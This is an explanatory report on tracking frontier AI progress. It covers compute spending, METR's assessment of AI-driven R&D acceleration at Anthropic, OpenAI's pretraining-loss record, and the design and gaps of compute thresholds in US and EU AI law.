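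Spending totals can also give early notice of growth. Anthropic buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, and its prospectus lists compute deals worth roughly $800 billion over the next decade, with start dates for many of them. Its spending reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI, more than in the entire first half. Outsiders who had read the contracts would have expected continued rapid growth. But the contracts don't include the number of chips or gigawatts the money will buy, and companies publish filings this detailed only when they decide to sell shares to the public.

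The strongest argument for tracking total compute is that a company can gain only so much R&D compute by taking chips away from serving customers. If R&D already has half of the compute, taking every chip from customers would double R&D compute, and a company could do that only once. For Anthropic in early 2026, the increase would have been about 50% at most. Total compute at both companies has been growing at least threefold a year, so a secret shift of this kind would add less R&D compute than a year of ordinary growth.

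Companies have much more room to reallocate compute within R&D. If final runs take a tenth of the R&D budget, a company could make them several times larger by postponing experiments, or halve them and barely increase the compute available for everything else. Neither change would alter the total. OpenAI's total grew rapidly in 2025, both when GPT-4.5 disappointed its users and when a smaller training run produced a better model.

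## Internal records of accelerating progress at Anthropic and OpenAI

Two publications in November 2026 gave outsiders an unusual view of progress inside leading AI companies. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, reported on eleven weeks with Anthropic's private data, and OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5. Both records show progress speeding up within the past year or so. METR attributes this mostly to AI that helps with research, and OpenAI mostly to its long-term spending on research and compute. An outsider watching chips and buildings would have had a fair chance of anticipating the acceleration OpenAI describes, but very little chance of anticipating the one METR describes.

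### METR's study at Anthropic

METR's staff had access to Anthropic's data from August 12 to October 29, and METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on November 5. The data included test scores for unreleased models, past figures for algorithmic efficiency, training compute by area, code output, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. Anthropic withheld a few items it considered too sensitive. METR also interviewed about 15 employees. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a newsletter commentary, quotes METR's findings at length.

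METR's main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes METR's estimate that Anthropic made as much progress on benchmarks in the past year as in the previous two years.

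METR's overall judgment is less precise than that interval. It believes Anthropic is improving its models on "well-specified tasks" about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were 1.3 or 3. METR's researchers disagreed on some points, according to NDTV. METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

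### Why faster growth in training compute was not the cause

METR is "confident" that the acceleration did not come from training compute growing faster than before. Anthropic may still have been adding a great deal of training compute, which would have improved its models. However, steady growth in compute can explain steady progress but not why the pace doubled.

A rough calculation shows how much this leaves for other causes to explain. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of comments on the forum LessWrong, gives the recent trend on Anthropic's index as 29 points a year, which implies about 15 before October 2025. Suppose that Anthropic's training compute grew fivefold a year throughout, like the industry's, and that each tenfold increase added 9 points, as it did within Meta's Llama families on Epoch AI's index. Compute then contributed about 6 points a year both before and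 after the change. Everything else went from 9 points a year to 23, so progress from better methods, data and post-training would have sped up about two and a half times, more than the headline figure. (The two indexes use different tests, and Anthropic's compute may not have followed the industry's trend, so this is only a guide to the size of the effect.)

METR attributes most of the current acceleration to Anthropic's heavy use of AI in research, but says other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) gives the researchers' estimate as about 80%. People still direct the work, and Anthropic's staff told METR that most of the gain came from AI assisting researchers rather than contributing on its own.

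Attributing the acceleration to AI is much less certain than measuring the index, because nobody could run Anthropic for a year without AI for comparison. Some of the evidence is self-reported. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that users of the company's best internal model estimated in informal polls and interviews that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice what staff had said about Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. Yet the company's models improved only about twice as fast. Employees may have overestimated the benefit, or other parts of the work, such as waiting for experiments to finish, may have sped up much less. METR itself calls the self-reports hard to interpret.

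METR's finding also covers only training compute. Anthropic's R&D compute spending rose almost fivefold between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026, according to its prospectus, and some of that must have gone to experiments and research agents. The acceleration may therefore have affected Anthropic's total compute, though outsiders could not distinguish this effect from that of other uses.

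### What the redactions hide

METR wrote about 100 pages, but Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR considered most informative. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk and say which findings depended on redacted evidence, but readers can't check the reasoning. METR acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgment more than would be ideal, and adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

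The missing analysis includes the part about bottlenecks. METR saw no sign that a shortage of training compute, experiment compute, data or new algorithms would stop the acceleration over the next 12 months. But it changed its mind about individual bottlenecks several times as more data arrived, and says it isn't confident in its current view. A compute monitor would want to see the evidence for this finding more than for any other, because if experiment compute were about to become scarce, Anthropic would soon have to buy much more of it, and outsiders might see the purchases.

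ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions. He argued that an exact account of what was driving the speedup would be commercially sensitive and show other developers how to go faster. He also acknowledged that outsiders have trouble judging the rate of progress because most of the research happens inside the companies.

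### Other explanations for Anthropic's acceleration

The break in Anthropic's trend could have the same cause as an earlier one at OpenAI. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread begun in 2024, nostalgebraist points out that the pace of the public index had already doubled in 2024, and that this reflected a speedup at OpenAI, which introduced reasoning models first. Anthropic's models didn't speed up until late 2025. Each company therefore sped up once, by a factor of about two, and both breaks could reflect the arrival of large-scale reinforcement learning, a year or more later at Anthropic. Nobody credited AI research assistants with the 2024 break, because the agents of the time weren't good enough.

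METR's account is partly compatible with this, since it allows for other large causes in late 2025 and describes AI's contribution as growing over time. A late switch to reinforcement learning should produce a faster but steady pace, as it did at OpenAI, whereas the pace should keep rising if AI is doing more and more of the research. Thirteen months of data from one company is limited evidence for distinguishing between the two explanations.

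Model size is another possible cause of the acceleration. Claude Mythos models are larger than Claude Opus models, which had been Anthropic's largest, and scores jumped when Mythos arrived in spring 2026. Todd warned at the time, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, that such a jump might come from an unusually large increase in training compute that the company couldn't repeat. METR was able to check this against Anthropic's own figures and rejected it as the cause of the acceleration. But dprkay redrew METR's chart and found that a one-time jump at Mythos, followed by growth 1.63 times as fast as before, also fits the data well. That would still be an acceleration, but a smaller one.

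### OpenAI's record of pretraining loss

On November 22, OpenAI published a post by its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, with the pretraining loss of 13 models. The test data were a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that the company had held out of training. Pachocki reports loss as log-perplexity. For each token, this takes the probability that the model had given to the token that actually came next, and averages the negative logarithm of those probabilities:

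log-perplexity = average of −ln(p)

If p were always 1, the loss would be 0. Raising e to the power of minus the loss gives a typical value of p (its geometric mean), assuming that OpenAI uses natural logarithms, as most researchers do.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token | Ability Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
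| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| The model that began solving open mathematical problems | About 0.76 | 47% | "Groundbreaking" mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 50% | Unknown |

The differences in loss look tiny compared with the changes in what the models could do. Pachocki describes the new abilities as latent in the pretrained model and emerging as loss falls. He acknowledges that it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects more "transformative capabilities" at a loss of 0.68–0.70 but does not know what they will be.

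OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for over a year before the one at 0.76 began to produce important results. Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that post-training, inference methods and nearly everything else improved over the same months, so the timing doesn't show that lower loss caused the breakthrough.

Pachocki attributes the steep fall in loss during 2026 mostly to long-term investments in research and compute, and to a lesser extent to automation. He adds that AI contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. This doesn't contradict METR's finding at Anthropic, because the index measures finished models, after reinforcement learning, while loss measures only the results of pretraining.

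### How much faster loss has been falling

Two days later, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted two connected straight lines to OpenAI's figures. The lines fit best when they met in February 2026. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year before then and 0.156 a year afterward, 7.1 times as fast. The analysis left out one internal OpenAI model that appears on the company's chart.

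Standard scaling laws would suggest a slowdown instead. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' equation, it takes about 100 times the compute to halve the gap between a model's loss and the floor, the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. If the floor is 0.5 and a model's loss is 0.9, the first hundredfold increase in compute lowers the loss by 0.2, the second by 0.1 and the third by 0.05. If compute grows at a steady rate, each year's drop in loss should be smaller than the last.

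OpenAI's loss did the reverse, so either effective compute in pretraining began to grow much faster or the methods improved in a way that the old curve doesn't capture. The amount of growth needed depends heavily on the floor, which nobody knows. Under Hoffmann and colleagues' rule, a fall from 0.9 to 0.744 in a year takes about 27 times the effective compute if the floor is 0.5, but only 3.5 times if the floor is zero. Industry trends of fivefold growth in compute and threefold growth in efficiency would together supply 15 times. The pace before 2026 needed growth of only 1.2 to 1.5 times a year. (The rule comes from models trained on general text, and may not hold closely for OpenAI's code.)

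On these numbers, the slow years are at least as strange as the fast one. Loss fell by an average of 0.022 a year over that period, but unevenly. It fell by about 0.08 between GPT-3.5 in 2022 and GPT-4 in March 2023 and then, as Mowshowitz observes, barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The fall in 2026 looks extraordinary compared with that plateau, but not compared with the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

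gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread, argues that public information largely explains the kink. OpenAI had widely known trouble scaling up pretraining for about two years. Greg Brockman described a model code-named Spud, from around March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. Once OpenAI had fixed its pretraining, it could apply all that research together and quickly use the hardware that had accumulated in the meantime. GPT-6.2 Astra, or an internal model sharing its pretraining, would have followed five or six months after Spud, which leaves time for a three- or four-month training run.

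gw calls this the null hypothesis to beat, and criticizes METR for omitting it. It has the advantage of agreeing with OpenAI's own account, and it needs no recursion in which AI improves AI. It also makes a prediction. A backlog can run out, and if it does, the fall in loss should slow. At the 2026 pace, OpenAI would go from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months. At the pre-2026 pace, the same step would take almost three years.

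### Doubts about loss as a measurement

The philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the shape of OpenAI's curve could be an artifact of how the company measured it. Mowshowitz, who relays the concern, doubts this but considers it possible, partly because OpenAI acknowledges that the held-out sample is small.

The choice of test data could produce such an artifact. Pachocki warns that loss on code is a poor guide to the general ability of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what OpenAI trained them on. If OpenAI put more code into its training data in 2026, or more code resembling its own, loss on the sample would fall faster than loss on other text. OpenAI chose its codebase because it relies on that measure most internally. This is a reason to take the numbers seriously, but it doesn't show that they represent general progress. Measuring the same models' loss on a fixed body of ordinary prose would be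 a good check.

A change of tokenizer, the software that cuts text into tokens, may also have distorted the earlier part of the record. OpenAI moved to a new one with GPT-4o, and Mowshowitz notes a concern that the published figures may not correct for it. For example, if a model has a total prediction error of 900 on a passage, its loss is 0.90 per token when the old tokenizer cuts the passage into 1,000 tokens, but 1.00 when the new one cuts it into 900 longer tokens. The model would look worse even though it was just as good. An uncorrected change in this direction would make progress after GPT-4 look slower than it was and exaggerate the contrast with 2026. It couldn't explain the fall in 2026 itself unless OpenAI had changed tokenizers again.

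In a small independent comparison, Microsoft tested its own MAI-2 base model on the same held-out sample, with OpenAI's permission, and reported 0.819, close to the figure for the base model of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies use the same tokenizer, so the numbers are comparable. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested that companies with different tokenizers report the error per byte of text instead, so that tokenizer differences don't affect the comparison. They would still need test data that all of them could access and none had trained on.

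Anthropic published its own loss curve on December 4. It also falls over time, but the two curves are based on different test data, so they can't be used to rank the companies. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes loss as an excellent research tool that can help forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning.

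Pachocki lists the same gap among the weaknesses of his measure. Letting a model reason step by step greatly increases what it can do but leaves its loss unchanged. The lowest possible loss is also unknown. As models approach it, loss will fall more slowly even if each small gain brings a larger leap in ability, so a flattening curve could be falsely reassuring. Google DeepMind researchers cited in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* also caution that a low perplexity score, which means a model predicts text well, does not prove that the model is accurate.

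### What compute alone would have shown

Compute was a good guide to OpenAI's pretraining progress. The plateau in loss overlaps with the period when most of the best models used less than three times GPT-4's training compute. Loss fell steeply as OpenAI received much more hardware. People following the construction at Abilene could see that hardware coming, but they could not have predicted how far loss would fall, because the fall also depended on two years of accumulated research that was not visible in the same way.

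But OpenAI released o1 and GPT-5 during those same plateau years. Judged by loss, the company made almost no progress between early 2023 and late 2025, and its pretraining compute would have given much the same impression. Neither measure captures these advances, though loss does reflect better pretraining methods, which compute misses, and a company can measure it before post-training begins. Outsiders got OpenAI's figures only when the company chose to release them.

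Even with a perfect record of Anthropic's training compute, an observer who extrapolated from the relationship between compute and capability up to October 2025 would have underestimated the company's models by about 14 index points a year later. That is nearly a year of progress at the old rate.

Public test results gave a better warning than anything to do with chips. nostalgebraist finds Anthropic's break using only the ordinary public index. The internal models mainly made the speedup clearer. Mowshowitz reports that including them raised the estimated speedup to 1.9, from about 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document. He thinks that with public models alone, a person could still have argued for a single jump at Mythos and no other change in pace.

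Working from outside the companies in spring 2026, Todd looked at benchmarks, revenue, researchers' productivity and the price of compute, and found hints of an acceleration but no firm evidence. Compute prices could be a sign of acceleration because, if algorithms improve quickly while the supply of chips grows at its normal rate, each chip becomes more valuable and should cost more to rent. Todd thought prices might be rising, but growing demand from customers would also raise them.

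### Unreleased models

METR's study included three unreleased Anthropic models, called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. According to The Indian Express, they finished training in July, August–September and September–October, respectively. The public learned of Model 2 from Anthropic's August risk report. A meter on the right data center might have detected the training runs, but it couldn't have shown that Anthropic was keeping the models for its own use, or what it was using them for.

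How far ahead these models were depends on the test. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz writes that Model 2 was only 1.5 points ahead on Anthropic's index, which he puts at about a month of progress. dprkay finds gaps of 1.6 to 1.7 points between internal models and public ones of the same date, or three weeks of progress at the current pace. But on a test of how well models could replace Anthropic's researchers, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview and 50.3% for Mythos 5. Mowshowitz suspects that Anthropic specialized Model 2 for internal work.

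A small gap on a general index can therefore hide a larger one in the skill most relevant to further acceleration. This matters because Anthropic's safety policy includes an early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company's models of mid-July had plausibly crossed it. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low, but the two disagreed about whether the threshold had been crossed. Both had access to private data, and nobody without it could have joined the dispute.

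### Whether the gains carry over to real work

METR limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks because the tests behind the index need answers that someone can check. Much of a researcher's work doesn't have such answers. According to a summary in METR's *Notes*, METR found in March 2026 that project maintainers would have rejected about half of the code changes from recent AI agents that had passed the tests in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used programming benchmark.

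Ramez Naam makes the broadest version of this criticism in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. Companies have begun to publish data on how long a task their models can complete in everyday work. Naam argues, based on data from OpenAI and Google, that estimates extrapolated from the capability index greatly overstate the length of research task that AI can complete in practice. He attributes this to a selection effect, because test designers need tasks that a computer can grade, and these are tidier than real ones.

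Internal measures of output have the opposite problem, because they may count work that is worth little. By the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers were each contributing eight times as much code a day as before, but Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says this almost certainly overstates the real productivity gain. Thomas Kwa of METR nevertheless argues, in a piece listed in its *Notes*, that under standard economic assumptions an eightfold increase implies that coding agents alone make individual researchers more than twice as productive.

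If tests had always overstated useful ability by the same proportion, progress in real work would still have sped up as much as the index did. But Naam claims that the gap between test scores and useful ability is widening, which would weaken the evidence for an acceleration. Between June and October, the length of task that OpenAI's models could complete internally with 80% success grew much more slowly than benchmark-based forecasts predicted. If the same was true at Anthropic, part of the 1.9-fold speedup consists of models getting better at the kind of task that tests contain.

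In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) also concluded from METR's tests of public models that the abilities most relevant to AI research were becoming harder to measure even as they rapidly improved. Naam's comparison uses hardly any data from Anthropic, because the company had not published figures as detailed as those from OpenAI and Google. Outsiders can't yet compare the index with everyday work at Anthropic, the one company where METR has measured an acceleration from the inside.

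## How compute thresholds have worked in law

METR saw Anthropic's internal data only because the company agreed. A law can require companies to share such data, but it has to define which companies or models it covers. The main laws on frontier AI do this with a compute threshold, an amount of training compute above which a developer has extra duties. American rules have mostly used 10²⁶ operations, and the European Union uses 10²⁵.

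### Thresholds in the United States

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, issued in October 2023, required developers to report to the federal government on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They had to describe the training, how they protected the finished model and how it performed in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. The order also covered data centers, for which Ansari gives the threshold as clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, with connections faster than 100 gigabits a second. Reaching that speed takes about 100,000 H100s, the size of Colossus 1 in September 2024.

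These numbers were meant to apply only until the Commerce Department set its own, according to Caputo (2025), *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*. President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, in January 2025. xAI's Grok-3, released a month later, was the first model above 10²⁶ in Epoch AI's data, according to *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025). The main threshold was therefore in force for almost 15 months, and no model known to exceed it was released in that time, although xAI had probably done much of Grok-3's training before the order was revoked.

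California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. It also sets its threshold at 10²⁶ operations, counting the original training run and the developer's later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes. Developers of models above that threshold must publish a report when they release one and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework and regularly send the state a summary of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models. These summaries could cover models like the three unreleased ones that METR studied.

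New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of compute to train, as well as models distilled from them if the distillation cost more than $5 million. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators on amendments, including a $500 million revenue test, to bring it closer to California's law.

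Congress has not enacted a compute threshold for models, but at least one pending bill would. Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would make developers submit systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to a federal testing program before release. The three chip bills that lawmakers want to include in the defense bill regulate hardware and chipmaking equipment, and none of them uses a model's training compute.

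### The European threshold

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The model's developer must then assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect it against theft and attack. The European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the law as of July 27, 2026, still uses this threshold.

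The presumption can be wrong in either direction, and the law provides ways to correct both errors. A developer can argue that a model above the threshold is not among the most advanced. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold, using criteria that include the model's size, training data and compute (listed at artificialintelligenceact.eu).

A lower threshold of 10²³ FLOP helps decide whether a model counts as general-purpose. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) chose this number as typical for a model with a billion parameters, and call compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capability. In their examples, a model with 3.8 billion parameters falls below the threshold, at 7.5 × 10²² FLOP, while one with only 600 million is above it, at 1.3 × 10²³, because its developer trained it on eleven times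 as much text. A model that can only transcribe speech or play chess doesn't count as general-purpose, however much compute was used to train it.

| Rule | Model threshold (FLOP) | Main duties | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | 10²⁶ (10²³ for biological models) | Reporting to the federal government | Revoked in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | Risk assessment, incident reports, security | In force |
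| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Public reports, incident reports; more for large companies | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10²⁶ | Safety plans and incident reports | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act | 10²⁶ | Federal testing before release | Pending in Congress |

The European duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. On August 29, it sent its first formal requests for information, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. One group of requests concerned safety, security and outside evaluations, and another went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. Companies whose models were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to bring those models into compliance.

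### What the European rule counts

Under the guidelines, developers should count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities, with some exceptions. This includes pretraining, fine-tuning, and the inference that produces private synthetic data, even if the developer discards most of that data. If a model writes 100 practice solutions and the developer trains on the best 10, the compute for all 100 counts. By the same logic, the compute for attempts a model generates during reinforcement learning should count too. The legal total therefore includes more than many published estimates of training compute do.

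Developers can leave out evaluations, failed experiments, the training of a teacher model used for distillation, and research that improves a model only through "lessons learnt by humans". These exceptions keep the calculation manageable, but they exclude most of what a leading company spends on R&D compute.

The wording about humans may also become hard to apply. If AI agents design the experiments and decide what to change, humans are no longer the only ones learning from them, and a developer could reasonably ask whether those experiments now count.

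Developers may use either of the two standard methods of estimating training compute, and the result has to be accurate to within 30%. A developer that expected to use 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore use almost 1.2 × 10²⁵ and still be within the allowed error.

The Commission expects this estimate before the large pretraining run begins. A developer that foresees crossing the threshold has two weeks to notify the Commission and must give the expected total compute to two significant figures. The Commission should therefore learn the approximate size of a three- or four-month run months before the model's release, much earlier than the public usually does. It doesn't learn how capable the model will be, though a developer that contests the classification should include forecasts of the model's test scores.

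The European Commission has to rely on the developer to report total compute accurately. Ansari found that neither the European Union nor the United States had set up an independent technical way to check reported compute or to confirm that a developer had disclosed every relevant run.

A company that modifies someone else's model generally takes on duties of its own if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. For a model the size of GPT-4o, which Epoch AI estimates took 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, the threshold would be about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. An outside company that improved GPT-4o as much as o1 did would probably have stayed far below that threshold, because o1 took so little extra training. The Commission treats the threshold as a guide, so it could still decide that such a change was significant. It concedes that few modifications currently cross the threshold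 and describes the rule as mainly for the future.

If the original developer changes a model, the guidelines treat the result as the same model, even if its abilities are very different. The developer must still assess its risks, and the extra compute counts toward the model's total.

### How many models exceed each line

In its last full review, in mid-2025, Epoch AI found 33 publicly disclosed models at or above 10²⁵ FLOP and could not confidently rule out another 22. The number of models the law covered may have been different, because Epoch AI doesn't follow the Commission's counting rules exactly and not every model on its list was available in Europe.

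The list includes many models that were no longer close to the frontier in compute. Of the 25 with a numerical estimate, 19 used less than a tenth as much as Grok-3, which Epoch AI puts at 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Some of these, including GPT-4, were leading models when they came out, but others never were. Huawei's Pangu Ultra, for example, appeared two months after Grok-3 with about one-fortieth of its compute. If the threshold is meant to identify the most advanced models, it should not have included Pangu Ultra. Three of the 33 models, Sora and two versions of Veo, are video generators, which are hard to compare with language models.

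Classification is especially uncertain near the threshold, and nine of the 25 estimates are less than twice the threshold. Only nine of the 33 models have what Epoch AI calls high-precision estimates, and none of those nine came from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic. Test scores are also too imprecise to classify borderline models. When Epoch AI tried its score-based method on Qwen-2.5 72B, whose size and training data Alibaba had disclosed, the method gave 1.5 × 10²⁵, which is above the European threshold. The true figure was 7.9 × 10²⁴, which is below it.

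Far fewer models had crossed the American threshold of 10²⁶ by then. Only Grok-3 and Claude Opus 4 had estimates above it, and the range for Opus 4 ran from 5 × 10²⁵ to 2 × 10²⁶. The list has GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10²⁵, but Epoch AI's later estimates of its cluster and training time imply about 2.7 × 10²⁶ at typical utilization. Outsiders therefore can't be sure whether GPT-4.5 crossed the threshold, and they can be no surer about GPT-5, which probably used less compute.

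The number of models above each threshold is likely to grow quickly. In May 2025, Epoch AI projected that about 30 notable models would exceed 10²⁶ by the start of 2027, with alternative scenarios giving 10 and 80. Its main projection for 2030 was 235. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10²⁵ by the end of 2028. Epoch AI's projections count a base model and everything built from it as one model, and leave out unannounced models.

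GPT-6 Astra's training compute was almost ten times the American threshold and a hundred times the European one. The American threshold is now about as far below the largest training run as the European threshold was in early 2025, before Grok-3.

### Capable models below the European line

Small reasoning models are the clearest examples of capable models that compute thresholds miss. OpenAI's o1-mini was at or near the frontier when it came out in September 2024. Because it was small, Epoch AI thinks it was probably below 10²⁵ FLOP, and says the same of o3-mini and o4-mini.

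DeepSeek-R1 is a more serious miss, because its developer had no better-known model above the threshold. Its base model, V3, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and the reasoning training added little. R1 therefore used less than half the threshold amount of compute, yet it came within about a month of the frontier.

Whether a compute threshold should catch a new model that only reaches an older level of capability depends on the purpose of the law. Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B scores 145 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, well above the 130 of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Epoch AI estimates was over the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. Because Qwen uses only about 3 billion parameters for each token, by the standard rule it would have needed more than 550 trillion training tokens to reach that threshold, about 15 times the largest amount in the Commission's examples.

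The Commission might not regard this as an error. It says the standard for "high impact capabilities" will rise with the most advanced models. But if a model with a score of 145 could help someone do serious harm, being about a year behind the frontier would not make it safe.

### The dispute over using compute as a filter

Heim and Koessler defend training compute as a first filter for identifying models that need a closer look. A developer can calculate it easily and roughly predict it before training starts, and an outsider can in principle check it against records of chip use. Because large training runs are expensive, a high threshold mostly affects companies that can afford to comply. Heim and Koessler agree that compute is a crude measure of risk, and think evaluations of the identified models should determine the developer's precautions.

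Hooker (2024), in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the relationship between compute and risk is too uncertain and changes too quickly for a fixed compute threshold to work. Better data, fine-tuning and extra compute when the model is used can all improve a model without much more training compute. In one of Hooker's examples, Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters outperforms Falcon 180B, a model more than twenty times as large released the year before.

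Research on test scores gives each side some support. Training compute tracks capability closely within a model family but much less well across developers, and laws have to compare models from different developers.

For a filter, though, missing a model is worse than wrongly selecting one, because evaluations can clear a wrongly selected model but can't correct a miss if nobody runs them. The misses at 10²⁵ therefore weaken Heim and Koessler's case more than the long list of aging models does. Still, most of the leading companies' main models exceeded that threshold in mid-2025. A regulator that used it to decide which companies to contact would have found OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI but missed DeepSeek.

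The laws also rely on the threshold more than Heim and Koessler recommend. In Europe, developers take on duties as soon as a model crosses it, and those duties continue while the Commission considers any objection. California imposes duties on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, without first testing whether the models are dangerous.

In September 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill with thresholds of 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs. He objected that it could give the public false confidence by focusing on the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed SB 53, a less strict bill that has the same compute threshold but mainly requires companies to disclose information.

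Bommasani (2025), in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, writes that there is no scientific consensus on the question and describes the basic problem as a trade-off. Regulators can measure training compute fairly reliably, but it may predict risk badly. Data on how people use a released model may reveal more about its risk but are harder to collect, and would arrive too late to warn of a new capability.

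### Rules written for pretraining

Caputo makes the broader criticism that laws could stop fitting the technology just as they come into force. While bigger pretraining runs were the main source of progress, regulators could monitor a few companies by tracking their chips, and could roughly predict how much better the next model would be. If pretraining reached a limit and progress continued by other means, more companies might produce frontier models, and in more varied ways.

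Caputo also expected the European threshold to matter more in practice than a mere presumption should. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, can't test every model that might have advanced capabilities. The threshold gives it a simple way to choose which ones to test, even when it doesn't reflect the real source of a model's abilities.

As Caputo warned, the reasoning models of 2024 and 2025 improved in ways that their training compute hardly reflected. The rest of Caputo's argument has held up less well. Caputo wrote in early 2025, when several companies were reportedly disappointed with their largest runs, and OpenAI has since returned to much larger ones. The later guidelines also address one of Caputo's objections by counting synthetic data and fine-tuning. A threshold on training compute is still a reasonable way to find the largest projects, but it is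 poor at detecting sudden improvements that come from something other than more training compute.

The largest remaining gap is inference, the compute used to run a model. In *Beyond Training* (September 2026), Ansari surveyed the EU AI Act, Executive Order 14110 and Britain's voluntary approach, and found that none attaches a duty to it. The survey didn't include the California or New York laws, but California's definition also leaves out inference, because it counts only the compute used to train a model and later change it.

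A developer can use this gap without hiding anything. Ansari suggests that if a model needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training to solve a problem in one attempt, a model trained with 10²⁴ might solve it by reasoning for longer or making many attempts. These figures are illustrative, and the amount of inference needed to make up for less training would vary between tasks. But the second model would be far below every 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ threshold, and its users could decide how much compute to use on each problem.

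Ansari reviews twenty ways to monitor or control inference, and some commercial technology already exists for fifteen of them. None would be adequate against a determined state that ran the model itself. A duty on inference would also intrude more on ordinary users than a training threshold, which concerns only the developer, because it might require a company to examine individual requests. Inference is so widespread that a simple limit on total inference would mostly identify popular products.

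### Proposed repairs

The simplest fix is to change the threshold, which Article 51 requires the Commission to do when necessary to keep up with technology. The Commission made a review of the threshold one of its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). Ansari reports that Erben and colleagues recommend raising it to 10²⁶, with regular reviews. If frontier training compute keeps growing fivefold a year, it will rise tenfold in about 17 months, so a single tenfold increase in the threshold would soon need another.

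Whether a compute threshold should rise over time depends on the law's purpose. Raising it keeps the law focused on the leading developers. But a law meant to catch a particular danger would need to lower its threshold as algorithms become more efficient, so a single threshold can't serve both purposes for long.

A threshold could instead move automatically, for example by covering every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute of the largest known run. Historically, about three notable models a year have met that test, and Epoch AI's main projection for 2030 is 11, so the list would stay short. However, regulators would have to know the size of the largest run, and developers would need some notice of where the line was. The rule would also free developers from their duties for older models whenever a leading developer trained a much larger one, even if the older models were as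 dangerous as before.

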